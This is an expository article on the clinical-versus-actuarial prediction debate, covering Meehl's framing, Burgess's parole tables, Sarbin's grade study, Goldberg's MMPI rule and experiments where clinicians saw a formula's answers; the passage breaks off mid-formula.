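# Clinical versus actuarial prediction as a precedent for human-machine judgment

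## What Meehl asked and how experts and formulas are compared fairly

Clinical versus actuarial prediction is a long-running question in psychology and the study of decision-making about whether an expert who weighs up a case in their head predicts what will happen better or worse than a fixed rule drawn from records of earlier cases. Parole boards, psychiatric hospitals, universities and employers all face this question because they have to make decisions about people before they can see how those people will behave. Researchers have compared experts with rules since the 1920s, and in most of the comparisons the rule has matched the expert or done better. Those results now serve as a precedent for a newer situation, in which a doctor, a judge or a manager sees a computer's prediction and remains free to depart from it.

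Paul Meehl (1920–2003), an American clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the question its standard form. His 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed the comparisons then available. *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (Lilienfeld and Waller, 2005) also lists his work on schizophrenia, personality assessment and the shortcomings of significance tests. Meehl had personal reasons to think about bad judgment. According to the biographical entry *Meehl, Paul Everett*, his father killed himself during the Great Depression, and his mother died five years later of a brain tumor that her doctors had misdiagnosed.

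Meehl also belonged to both camps he was comparing. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how the Freudian tradition drew him to psychology in high school, and how he then studied at Minnesota under strict behaviorists who were hostile to Freud and devoted to statistics. He practiced psychotherapy himself. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956), he borrowed Bertrand Russell's labels for the two sides of his profession, the "simpleminded" and the "muddleheaded."

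### The question

Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula predicts better when both have the same facts about a person and only a few things can happen to that person. He had in mind questions such as whether an applicant will do well in law school, whether a prisoner will commit new crimes on parole, or whether shock therapy will relieve a patient's depression. In each case somebody must choose an action, the answer is close to yes or no, and the predictions can later be scored against what actually happens, the outcome.

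Any such prediction involves two jobs. Someone has to collect facts, by interviewing the person, giving a test or reading the file. Then a person or a procedure has to combine those facts into one prediction. Meehl's dispute is only about the second job. People often mistake it for a dispute between interviews and tests, but Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, insist that "clinical" and "statistical" refer to ways of combining data, whatever the data's source. A psychologist's rating of how anxious a patient seemed can go into an equation just as the patient's age can, and a psychologist who predicts by judgment can take test scores into account.

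The same three writers had given the standard definitions in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), using life insurance as their example. An insurance agent who personally judges from an applicant's risk factors how long the applicant will live is using the clinical method. If the agent instead looks up the same facts in a table that relates them to recorded life expectancy, the method is actuarial. Clinical judgment, in any field, means a prediction or diagnosis that a person reaches by combining the facts in their head. Mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Actuarial prediction is mechanical prediction whose rule is based on recorded outcomes of past cases.

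To be actuarial, a procedure must be automatic and rest on relations established from data. Dawes, Faust and Meehl imagined a computer program that prints "dependency traits" whenever a certain response turns up on a psychological test, because a clinician would have written that. The program is mechanical because it never varies, but it is not actuarial because it only automates the clinician's opinion, which may be wrong. Actuarial prediction does not require a computer either. In one of the studies Meehl reviewed, a clerk put two numbers per student into an equation.

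Many practitioners have replied that there is nothing to argue about because they use both methods. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, accept this reply for research, where ideas come from both case studies and statistics, but reject it for decisions. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee, looking at the same file, predicts failure, the school must choose which prediction to follow because it cannot both admit and refuse the applicant.

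### One person and many

The psychologist Gordon Allport raised an older and more basic objection in 1942. He argued that we can't infer anything about a particular delinquent from an 80% reoffending rate among delinquents from broken homes, because that person is either certain to reoffend or certain not to. Psychological causation, Allport wrote, is "always personal and never actuarial." Recht contrasts this with the medical statistician Bradford Hill's reply that if every patient really were unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients would be as useless as the statistician's table. Meehl agreed with Allport that cases are unique, but his position was closer to Hill's.

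Grove and Meehl illustrate the point with a thought experiment. A dictator forces you to play Russian roulette once and offers two six-chamber revolvers, one with one live round and the other with five. Nobody would say that the odds do not matter because there will be only one shot. That seems right, and it answers Allport as far as prediction goes. Even if a person's future is already settled by causes that we could in principle discover, a predictor who has not discovered them still needs the best available odds. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, judged that nobody had significantly improved on Meehl's defense of applying group frequencies to single people.

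Scoring works on the same principle. A comparison adds up results over many cases, and Recht writes the average score as

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(p_i, y_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction for person $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome, and $S$ is whatever scoring everyone agreed on in advance, for example 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Now take 100 parolees whose files are identical in every recorded respect, 70 of whom will stay out of trouble. Predicting success for all 100 gives 70 correct predictions. An expert who tries to pick out the 30 failures, with nothing but those identical files to go on, can only guess. On average 9 of the 30 people the expert names will really fail, and 49 of the other 70 will really succeed, which makes 58 correct. Recht concludes that statistical rules win "almost by definition" once everybody has agreed to score by averages.

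The argument is sound, but it shows only that *some* fixed rule does at least as well as any expert who uses the same facts. The rule someone actually builds may not be that one. The builder has to estimate the 70 from past parolees, who may have been few or from a different decade. And an expert who knows something about the 100 people that is not in the files can divide them into groups that the formula cannot tell apart. Experts and formulas therefore have to be compared in practice, and the design of those comparisons matters a great deal.

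### What makes a comparison fair

The expert and the formula must predict the same cases. In some studies, experts could reserve judgment on anyone they found doubtful, while the formula had to cover everybody. Suppose an expert skips the 40 hardest of 100 patients and is right about 48 of the other 60, or 80%. The formula is right about 74 of all 100, so it appears less accurate. But if 50 of its correct predictions fall among the expert's 60 patients, it was right about 83% of them. Grove and Meehl excluded such comparisons from their meta-analysis (a pooled statistical summary of many studies). But they kept studies in which an answer of "maybe" clearly meant a middling degree of certainty, and coded yes, maybe and no as 1, 2 and 3.

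The expert should have either the same facts as the formula or more. Facts that only the expert has are private information, ranging from a remark in an interview to the rare fact that overturns a prediction altogether, which the literature calls a broken leg. The expert is deliberately allowed this advantage because a loss then can't be blamed on having less information than the formula. If an expert with private information wins, nobody can tell whether the expert combined the facts better or simply had better facts. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl gathered, the clinicians had everything the formula had and more, and no study gave the formula more facts than the clinicians.

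The person who records the outcome should also be independent of the people who predicted it. Grove and Meehl suspect that in an early study of shock therapy, hospital staff both made the forecasts and judged the results, which would have made their forecasts look more accurate than they were.

The remaining condition, which protects the expert, is that the formula must be tested on cases that were not used to build it. Statisticians call this cross-validation. Without it, a formula can look accurate by chance. Suppose we take eight past students, four of whom passed a course, and collect twenty yes-or-no facts about each that have nothing to do with passing, such as whether they were born in an even month or whether their street number is odd. Each fact is effectively a coin toss, but there is about a 77% chance that at least one of the twenty will match the results (or their exact reverse,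 which is just as useful) for at least seven of the eight students. Someone searching for a rule would find that fact and report a formula that is at least 87.5% accurate. On the next eight students, it would be right about half the time.

Formulas usually capture some real relationships, so they lose some of their accuracy on new cases but not all of it. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces an example from Meehl's book. A crude index built from first-interview data correlated .62 with later ratings of clients' progress in the sample used to build it, and .52 in a fresh sample of 47. It would be unfair to compare an expert's predictions for new cases with the .62, because the index had been fitted to the cases it was predicting. Meehl admitted that some of the formulas in his review had never been tested on new cases. He thought the crude weighting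 in many of the studies partly made up for this. Of the studies that combined several predictors, only seven had estimated the weights efficiently from data, while eight had assigned them by judgment or some other rough method. A formula that only counts items from a list drawn up beforehand loses little accuracy on new cases, because it wasn't fitted to the old ones.

### Three ways to keep score

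Studies report accuracy using different measures, and the choice of measure can change how an expert and a formula compare. In a hypothetical example, an expert and a formula each rate eight parolees' risk of reoffending on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating above 5 counts as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

| Parolee | Reoffended? | Formula's rating | Expert's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 9 | 8 |
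| B | yes | 8 | 7 |
| C | yes | 7 | 6 |
| D | yes | 4 | 1 |
| E | no | 6 | 9 |
| F | no | 3 | 4 |
| G | no | 2 | 3 |
| H | no | 1 | 2 |

The hit rate is the share of predictions that turn out right. The formula and the expert both miss D and E and get the other six right, so each has a hit rate of 75%. Hit rates are easy to understand, but they depend on how common the outcome is. If only one parolee in ten reoffended, someone who predicted "no" every time would have a hit rate of 90% but be of no use to a parole board.

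Validity is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It takes account of how far off a bad rating was. The formula's ratings average 7 for the four people who reoffended and 3 for the four who did not, while the expert's average 5.5 and 4.5. Validity is .73 for the formula and .18 for the expert. The expert made the same two mistakes as the formula but with great confidence, putting D at the bottom of the scale and E at the top.

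AUC, short for "area under the curve," is the chance that a rating ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This example has sixteen possible pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender. The formula ranks fifteen of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.94, and the expert ranks nine correctly, for an AUC of 0.56. Because AUC doesn't depend on the choice of cutoff, it suits risk scores that different courts or hospitals use in different ways.

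To compare studies that reported different measures, Grove and Meehl converted the results to a common scale. They counted a win only when the difference was large enough that it might matter in practice, and treated anything smaller as a tie. On their scale, hit rates of 50% and 60% differ by about as much as validities of .50 and .57.

### What Meehl left to clinicians

Meehl limited his question to problems with a short list of possible answers. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended problems, such as working out what is troubling a patient. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* he wrote that his experience as a therapist had persuaded him that clinicians have certain unique powers, but he doubted that straightforward prediction was a good place to demonstrate them.

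Meehl also left clinicians much of the work of finding the facts. Somebody has to notice that a patient's expression does not fit the story the patient is telling, and record it in a form that a formula can use. He allowed that clinicians may be good at noticing the unusual, and that this may lead them to a correct guess no table would have suggested. But he held that once a guess is definite enough to state, we should count how often guesses like it come true.

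Less of this work now needs a person. As Recht points out, Meehl remarked in 1986 that machines could barely recognize printed characters, but he did not rule out that better computers would improve pattern recognition. Hospitals now keep detailed electronic records, and language models can process the free text in them, so a growing share of what a clinician once had to notice and write down can reach a formula in other ways.

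## Parole, college grades and shock therapy: the studies behind Meehl's 1954 book

### Parole in Illinois

In 1923 the sociologist Hornell Hart proposed that parole boards score prisoners on facts related to success on parole, and work out from past cases how often men with each score broke the terms of their release. Ernest Burgess, a Chicago sociologist, tried the idea on Illinois records and published the results in 1928. He sorted paroled men by 21 factors, including type of offense, age, size of home community and father's nationality. A man's score was the number of factors on which he belonged to a group that violated parole less often than average. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier study that tested a formula's forecasts of human behavior against experts' forecasts.

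Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprinted Burgess's table of results:

| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Burgess also had forecasts from prison psychiatrists, who sorted men into likely successes, likely failures and doubtful cases. Later accounts of this comparison differ on the number of men, the number of psychiatrists and the accuracy of the count. Meehl's 1954 book, in extracts that Pollock reproduces, describes two psychiatrists and 1,000 men from three prisons. According to Meehl, the count was right in 76% of the cases where it predicted success and 69% of those where it predicted failure. Recht also reports 1,000 men and two psychiatrists but gives the count's accuracy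 as 86% and 51%. Grove and Meehl corrected the number of men to 3,000 and wrote of three psychiatrists.

Both sets of percentages for the count are right, because they use different cutoffs on the same table. If we predict success for everyone with seven points or more, that covers 890 men, of whom 681 (76%) kept to their parole. We then predict failure for the other 110, of whom 76 (69%) violated it. If we raise the cutoff to ten points, we predict success for 603 men, of whom 520 (86%) kept to their parole, and failure for 397, of whom 202 (51%) violated it.

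Schuessler confirms that Burgess studied 3,000 men, drawn equally from three prisons. But the men in Burgess's expectancy table add up to 1,000, and Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, labeled the table as covering 1,000 cases from the prison at Joliet. The percentages usually quoted for the count therefore describe a third of the men he studied. The number of psychiatrists is harder to settle, but two is the better documented figure. Meehl and Recht both give separate results for each of two psychiatrists, while Grove and Meehl give no results for a third.

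| Forecaster | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Count, success at 7 points or more | 76% | 69% |
| Count, success at 10 points or more | 86% | 51% |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |

Grove and Meehl concluded that the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. That is true only if the cutoff is seven points. With a cutoff of ten, the count matches or beats both psychiatrists on both kinds of prediction. It also classifies every man, whereas the psychiatrists left an unknown number in the doubtful category. The first psychiatrist's predictions of failure look especially weak. Of the men he expected to fail, 30% did, compared with 28.5% of all the men in the table. If his cases were typical, a parole board would have learned almost nothing from his predictions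 of failure.

Burgess's count had an unfair advantage. As Schuessler describes the scoring, Burgess used the violation rates of the same men he tested the count on to decide which groups earned a point. Grove and Meehl argue that the count needed no testing on fresh cases, because he fixed the list of factors beforehand and weighted them equally. With samples this large, the advantage was probably small, though not zero.

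The count was also only modestly more accurate than predicting success for every man. That rule would have been right about 715 of the 1,000, while the count, with a cutoff of seven, was right about 757, which is 15% fewer errors. The count ranked the men quite well, with an AUC of about 0.79 calculated from the table, but most had middling scores and few were more likely to fail than succeed. Two sociologists, Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan, later checked 22 published parole tables in the same way and found that they reduced errors by 16% on average.

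Parole tables went out of date as well. Illinois researchers built a new one in 1938 from 9,000 cases. Michael Hakeem followed 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found that, at every score level, they violated parole less often than the table predicted. Ohlin found the same among 8,013 men paroled between 1936 and 1944. Such a table may still rank men correctly while overstating each man's risk. Ohlin's remedy was to adjust the table every year, using the violations of men who had just finished their first year on parole.

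### Freshman grades

Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study is less open to objection. Its subjects were 162 students, 73 men and 89 women, who entered the arts college at the University of Minnesota in the fall of 1939. A clerk predicted each student's first-quarter grades by putting two numbers, high school rank and a college aptitude score, into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Five counselors from the university's counseling bureau, four of them with doctorates, made their own predictions on an eight-point scale. They had the same two numbers and much more, including further aptitude and achievement tests, a personality inventory, a test of vocational interests, and an eight-page form about such things as the student's hobbies, the books at home and whether there was a quiet place to study. Each student also had an interview with the counselor before classes began.

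For the women, the counselors' predictions correlated .69 with the grades and the equation's .70. For the men, the figures were .35 and .45. In 1954 Meehl reported no significant difference between the methods, but Grove and Meehl later called the men's gap significant. Meehl's first conclusion looks safer, because with 73 men a gap of .10 could easily be luck unless the two sets of predictions correlated at about .9 or more. A tie was still embarrassing for the counselors, because their interviews and files had added no measurable accuracy to a clerk's arithmetic.

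Two other college studies in Meehl's review had similar results. In 1936, Henry Chauncey, later president of the Educational Testing Service, arranged a comparison at Harvard between an equation and three members of the dean's office, using 100 entering freshmen. The equation used school ranks and examination scores. The officials, working separately, had the same information along with letters of recommendation and the students' own statements. All four sets of predictions had validities in the .60s. The equation came second, but the difference between it and the best official was too small to be meaningful with 100 students.

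A larger study by Melton compared a two-variable equation with fourteen graduate student counselors, who forecast the grades of 543 freshmen after interviewing each for up to an hour. Eleven counselors were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were more accurate, but not significantly. Melton also let counselors see the equation's prediction before they made their own. Their forecasts then tended to be worse than the prediction they had just seen, though this result was of borderline significance. The poor predictors did improve when they could see the equation's predictions, and caught up with the good ones.

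### Shock therapy

The largest gap came from a psychiatric hospital. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. It had 30 items, which psychiatric staff rated from the patient's history and examination. Some were nearly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others needed a good deal of Freudian interpretation, such as whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic." Wittman set the weight of each item by judgment, according to how often earlier studies had mentioned it and how important they had thought it. For comparison, the psychiatric staff gave their own forecast at a conference before treatment began. Grove and Meehl took the hit rates from Wittman's graph:

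| Actual result | Psychiatrists right | Scale right | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |

The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. Predicting "unimproved" for every patient would have been right 41% of the time. If the staff also judged the outcomes, as Grove and Meehl suspect, that would have favored the psychiatrists, so it cannot explain why they did worse.

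Wittman's scale consisted largely of psychiatrists' own impressions, so the psychiatrists evidently noticed things that mattered, but they did badly when they had to combine 30 such impressions in their heads. Meehl found the same thing in the study of therapy clients, where a crude index of first-interview ratings had held up in a new sample. The three skilled judges who had supplied the ratings also read the interviews and predicted directly which clients would make progress. Those predictions had no validity, and the judges did not agree with one another.

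### The count of studies in 1954

Meehl found between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly one defines a comparison. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more so. The exception was a 1953 study by Hovey and Stauffacher, in which the clinicians did better. In 1955 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that the study's chi-squares were inflated. Chi-squares are used to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, so Grove and Meehl rescored the study as a tie.

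Meehl was cautious about the total because almost all the studies predicted only success in school or training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. He thought it was too early for the sweeping conclusion that Sarbin had already drawn. He also complained that the reports gave too little information about the clinicians, one of whom was an "otherwise undescribed Bavarian physician" whose guesses nobody should take as a fair sample of clinical skill.

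Defenders of clinical judgment sometimes argued that the best clinician in a study, not the average one, should represent the method. Only five of the studies gave results for each clinician separately, and Meehl doubted that using the best clinician would change the overall tally much. The best forecaster in a study may also just be the luckiest, as may have been true of the Harvard official who slightly outperformed the equation. Researchers would have to follow the same clinicians over time to tell skill from luck.

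### Allport's objection

Gordon Allport claimed that group rates tell us nothing about one person, so these totals would not have persuaded him. The Russian roulette argument and Bradford Hill's remark about doctors' memories answer that claim. Grove and Meehl add the example of a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die of it. Her doctor gives the unacceptable reply that she is unique and should not want to be a mere statistic.

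Grove and Meehl admit that a harder problem remains, because everyone belongs to many groups at once and each group has its own rate. In their example, an actuary estimating Meehl's risk would start with the death rate for white men of 75, raise it for a damaged heart valve, lower it because he walked five miles a day and had given up smoking, and raise it again for an enlarged heart. Each figure is correct for its group, but none is simply Meehl's own chance of dying that year. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that still has enough cases to give a stable rate, but stability is a matter of degree, so his advice leaves open how narrow the group should be. Groups also shrink quickly as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, and Burgess's 21 factors, each scored one or zero, would divide his 3,000 men into more than two million.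 Burgess avoided this by adding up the points, which meant treating men with the same total as alike even if they had earned it in quite different ways.

Allport was right that the 67% violation rate of men with five or six points describes the group, not any one of them. But it doesn't follow that someone who studies the individual will predict better. That is a factual claim, and the results of Sarbin's counselors, who had met every student, are evidence against it. So is a less well-known parole study. In 1934 Ferris Laune, who thought that intimate knowledge of a man should add to what was in his file, asked several prison inmates to judge the prospects of 150 others whom they knew. By 1950 Ohlin and a colleague, Richard Lawrence, could check what had become of 110 of them. The inmates' hunches did slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than assuming the overall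 rate for everybody. The study was small, but it is hard to think of judges who knew more about how these men lived.

The roulette argument gives us good reason to prefer known odds to none, but it doesn't show that a particular table's odds are still right. Anyone can count a revolver's chambers, and the odds will be the same next year, whereas the odds in a parole table come from men released years earlier, and in Illinois they had changed by the time the board used them. Grove and Meehl would reply that a clinician's experience also goes out of date, and that nobody checks it. This seems correct, and it is a reason to keep checking the table.

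The argument also doesn't address fairness. Unlike the man with the revolver, a parole board chooses for somebody else, and Burgess's factors included the nationality of the prisoner's father. A prisoner could accept that the table was accurate and still object to staying in prison because of it. According to Recht, Burgess hoped that scoring would make parole more generous and less political, but a hit rate can't show whether it is fair to hold a man's background against him.

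### How clinicians took it

Meehl had trouble finding a publisher. Grove and Meehl write that when the book appeared, it aroused "considerable anxiety in the clinical community" and set off a rush of new comparisons, most of which had the same result. Readers mistook the book for an attack on interviews. They also objected that the most important information about a patient is in words, not numbers. Grove and Meehl answer that a clerk can code and count anything a clinician can write down.

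Some clinicians accepted the studies but thought that they themselves were exceptions. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who has never tracked their own accuracy has no grounds for claiming to be one of those exceptions. Grove and Meehl also reject the complaint that formulas cost too much. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

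In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that the research had had little effect on everyday decisions, least of all in clinical psychology, where the argument had started. They thought some clinicians did not know the evidence existed. Others dismissed it because it went against their training and theoretical loyalties, because they believed an equation dehumanized their patients, or because they agreed with Allport that group statistics do not apply to individuals.

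Meehl had been blunter in 1986, in a list of reasons that Pollock quotes. He began with "sheer ignorance," complaining that most of Minnesota's own doctoral trainees in clinical psychology did not know Bayes' theorem, the basic rule for updating a probability on new evidence. He also listed the fear of losing work to someone with a master's degree in biometry, the discomfort of a Freudian who has to admit that Freudian theory predicts nothing of practical importance about the patients, and a general resentment of computers, which he had noticed in himself when the subject was psychoanalysis. The list is plausible, but it is one experienced clinician's untested opinion of his colleagues.

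By the mid-1950s only Illinois kept its actuarial parole tables up to date and used them in choosing whom to release. Schuessler attributed this partly to law, politics and ideology, but he also thought the tables had not yet done much to reduce the uncertainty about any one man. He blamed the facts available to the people who built them, but he did not suggest that parole boards could do better without the tables.

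## Neurosis or psychosis: clinicians against Goldberg's rule

Defenders of clinical judgment could fairly say that the studies in Meehl's 1954 book had tested experts on the wrong things. Forecasting college grades from school rank may not take much skill, and nobody knew how good some of the clinicians were. Meehl then proposed having experts tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on a personality test, a task from his own field that he expected to suit them.

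Psychiatrists of the time used "neurosis" and "psychosis" as diagnoses. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes a neurotic patient as emotionally disturbed but basically in contact with social reality, and a psychotic patient as having withdrawn from the social world and lost contact with it. Misdiagnosis mattered because the two conditions called for different drugs, and the wrong ones could have serious side effects.

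The test was the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long list of true-or-false statements that patients answer about themselves. Scoring the answers gives a profile of eleven numbers. Most measure how closely the patient's answers resemble those of people with a particular disorder, and the others indicate how candidly the patient answered. Few patients match only one disorder, so a typical profile is mixed.

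Clinicians thought the skill lay in reading the profile as a whole, because a high score on one scale could mean different things depending on the others. Psychologists call such a relationship configural. Ganzach, a management researcher at Tel Aviv University, describes the common view that novices simply add up the facts while experts let the weight of one fact depend on the rest. Meehl wrote in 1959 that, according to MMPI lore, a formula that only adds and subtracts scores "should theoretically be a very poor substitute" for reading the pattern.

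### The rule

Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, looked for a formula that could do the job. He compared patients' profiles with the diagnoses they had when they left the hospital, and tried what Grove and Meehl call an extremely large number of ways to combine the scores. The most effective was very simple:

$$L + Pa + Sc - Hy - Pt$$

The rule classifies a patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more and as neurotic if it is below 45. *L* is the "lie" scale, on which people who deny ordinary small faults score high. *Pa* stands for paranoia, *Sc* for schizophrenia, *Hy* for hysteria and *Pt* for psychasthenia, an old word for a mixture of anxiety and obsession.

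A hypothetical patient scores 46 on L, 65 on Pa, 72 on Sc, 70 on Hy and 78 on Pt. The average score on each scale is 50, and clinicians usually treat anything above 70 as high. The first three scores add up to 183 and the last two to 148, so the total is 35 and the rule classifies the patient as neurotic. A clinician who noticed the high schizophrenia score (Sc) might have diagnosed psychosis, but the rule subtracts two other scores that are about as high. If the patient's Pt score had been 66 instead of 78, the total would have been 47 and the classification "psychotic."

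The rule is useful only for patients already known to have one condition or the other. An average person, with 50 on every scale, gets a total of 50, which the rule classifies as psychotic.

### The test on 861 patients

Meehl had collected profiles of 861 other patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and engaged 29 judges who were clinical psychologists or advanced students. Every judge rated all 861, which makes almost 25,000 judgments. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explains that the judges sorted the profiles in each setting into eleven steps from least to most psychotic, with the number of profiles at each step fixed in advance. A judge who thought psychosis was rarer than it really was therefore lost nothing by it. With the recorded diagnosis as the outcome, the validities were as follows:

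| Setting | Patients | Average judge | Best judge in that setting | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | .43 | .56 | .39 |
| B | 77 | .16 | .32 | .45 |
| C | 103 | .26 | .45 | .42 |
| D | 42 | .15 | .43 | .46 |
| E | 181 | .20 | .34 | .27 |
| F | 166 | .20 | .33 | .42 |
| G | 200 | .43 | .55 | .56 |
| All | 861 | .28 | .39 | .44 |

In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl give the rule's overall validity as .45. They report that the average judge classified about 62% of the patients correctly, the best judge about 67% and the rule about 70%. Calling every patient neurotic would have been right 53% of the time, since 47% were psychotic. Out of 861 patients, the rule classified about 69 more correctly than the average judge and about 26 more than the best judge.

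The 1989 article reports that the rule did no better than the average judge in three of the seven settings and led by .16 to .31 in the other four. The three must be A, E and G. Calling G a tie favors the judges, because the gap between .43 and .56 is larger than Grove and Meehl required for a win. By their standard, the rule won in five settings and tied in two.

The best judge in a setting did beat the rule in A, C and E. But Goldberg notes that the most accurate judge changed from setting to setting, so a hospital could not have known in advance whose opinion to trust. Averaging all 29 judges' ratings of each patient raised validity to .35, which is better than a typical judge but still worse than the rule. (Goldberg's main interest in 1970 was in formulas fitted to the judges' own ratings, and these did slightly better than the judges they imitated.)

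### What happened to the patterns

Goldberg kept looking for a method that would beat simple addition. In *The Search for Configural Relationships in Personality Assessment* (1969), he summarized ten years of work on the same diagnosis. Researchers had tried experts, profile typologies, Bayesian methods and the Perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks. None improved on a simple weighted sum when tested on new cases.

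Clinicians had not necessarily imagined the patterns. Leonard Rorer, Goldberg's colleague at the Oregon Research Institute, had a computer apply eleven decision procedures, some quite elaborate, to three facts that could each take four values. He reports in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures* that a weighted sum came close to reproducing most of the decisions. Even when the computer multiplied the three facts together, the correlation between its decisions and the sum was .88. The approximation fails when one fact reverses the meaning of another, as it would if a medical school preferred men with high test scores and women with low ones. Rorer and his colleagues had looked for realistic examples of such reversals for more than ten years and had found very few.

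MMPI profiles may contain real patterns that a simple sum captures well enough, but the judges' ratings added little valid information beyond that. Goldberg took the part of their ratings that no weighted sum of the scores could reproduce and correlated it with the part of the diagnosis that no weighted sum could predict. For a typical judge, the correlation was .08.

### Practice

Clinicians seldom learn whether a diagnosis was right, so the judges might simply have lacked practice with feedback. According to the 1989 article, Rorer and Goldberg gave them training packets of 300 new MMPI profiles with the correct diagnosis printed on the back of each. Judges made a diagnosis, then turned the profile over to check it. Some continued until they had made 4,000 practice judgments, enough for about thirteen passes through the packet. None of them reached the rule's 70%.

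The experiment shows that a few weeks of accurate feedback would not have closed the gap, at least for this test. It is weaker evidence that feedback is useless in general, because the eleven scores predict this diagnosis only moderately well. Someone who follows a good principle will still be wrong about many patients, and may abandon it after a run of bad luck.

### Showing the judges the answer

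Rorer and Goldberg then gave some of the judges, including all the experts, the rule's answer for each patient. The judges knew how accurate the rule was overall and were free to use or ignore its answers. They generally improved a little, but each would have done better by following the rule every time. Melton's counselors had done much the same when predicting freshman grades.

A later experiment repeated the design with baseball instead of psychiatry. According to Dawes and colleagues, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people which of the candidates, excluding pitchers, had won the National League's Most Valuable Player award in various years between 1940 and 1961. They told everyone, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time, a figure chosen to match the Goldberg Rule. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers.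 People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14. The knowledgeable group did worse, even though some of them probably remembered who had won, and they reported using the rule less often.

### Brain damage

Leli and Filskov (1984), in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, tried the same thing on a problem with a firmer outcome than a psychiatric diagnosis. They used the intelligence test records of 24 people, twelve with brain damage confirmed by medical tests, surgery or autopsy and twelve with no sign of it. The formula used only whether each person's IQ was higher than, about equal to or lower than expected from their education, and the same comparison for their occupation.

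The raters were five licensed psychologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of postdoctoral experience in this kind of assessment, and five interns who had not yet finished their doctorates. They judged the 24 records unaided, then judged them again with the formula's score and classification, "impaired" or "nonimpaired," printed on each one.

| | Unaided | With the formula's answer |
|---|---|---|
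| Interns | 15 of 24 (63%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Experienced psychologists | 14 of 24 (58%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Formula alone | 20 of 24 (83%) | |

The 1989 article gives the interns' second figure as 68%, which seems to be a mistake. More importantly, the table makes the people look worse than they were. Leli and Filskov counted a group as right about a record only if at least four of its five members were right, a rule that didn't apply to the formula. Under this rule, five raters who were each right 75% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would score only about 63%.

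The individual results give a fairer comparison. Unaided, one intern matched the formula and the other nine raters did worse. When the raters could see the formula's answers, that intern missed one more case of brain damage than before and fell behind it. Two of the experienced psychologists matched its 20 correct answers and a third got 21, but a lead of one record is no evidence of a real advantage.

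The formula had another advantage, because Leli and Filskov had first checked it on the same 24 records in 1979 and already knew that it scored 83% on them. The records were new at the time, and a later study with older people and Alzheimer's patients had comparable results, but a contest on fresh records might have been closer.

The psychologists improved mainly by giving fewer false alarms. Unaided, they failed to identify six of the twelve healthy people as healthy, but with the formula's answer they failed to do so for only one. Leli and Filskov thought the psychologists had been more willing than the interns to use the formula. In the baseball study, by contrast, the more knowledgeable people used the rule less. In both experiments, the people who relied more on the formula gained more from it.

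### Why people end up between

Suppose the rule correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 patients and the clinician 62. They agree on 64 patients, and are both right on 48 of those. On the other 36 they give opposite answers, so one of them is right each time. The rule is right on 22 of these and the clinician on 14.

Now the clinician sees the rule's answers. When the two agree, nothing changes. When they disagree, the clinician gives way half the time, but has no special ability to tell which cases to give way on. On average the clinician will then be right about 48 + 11 + 7 = 66 patients, halfway between the two. More generally,

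$$A = R + k(2q - 1)$$

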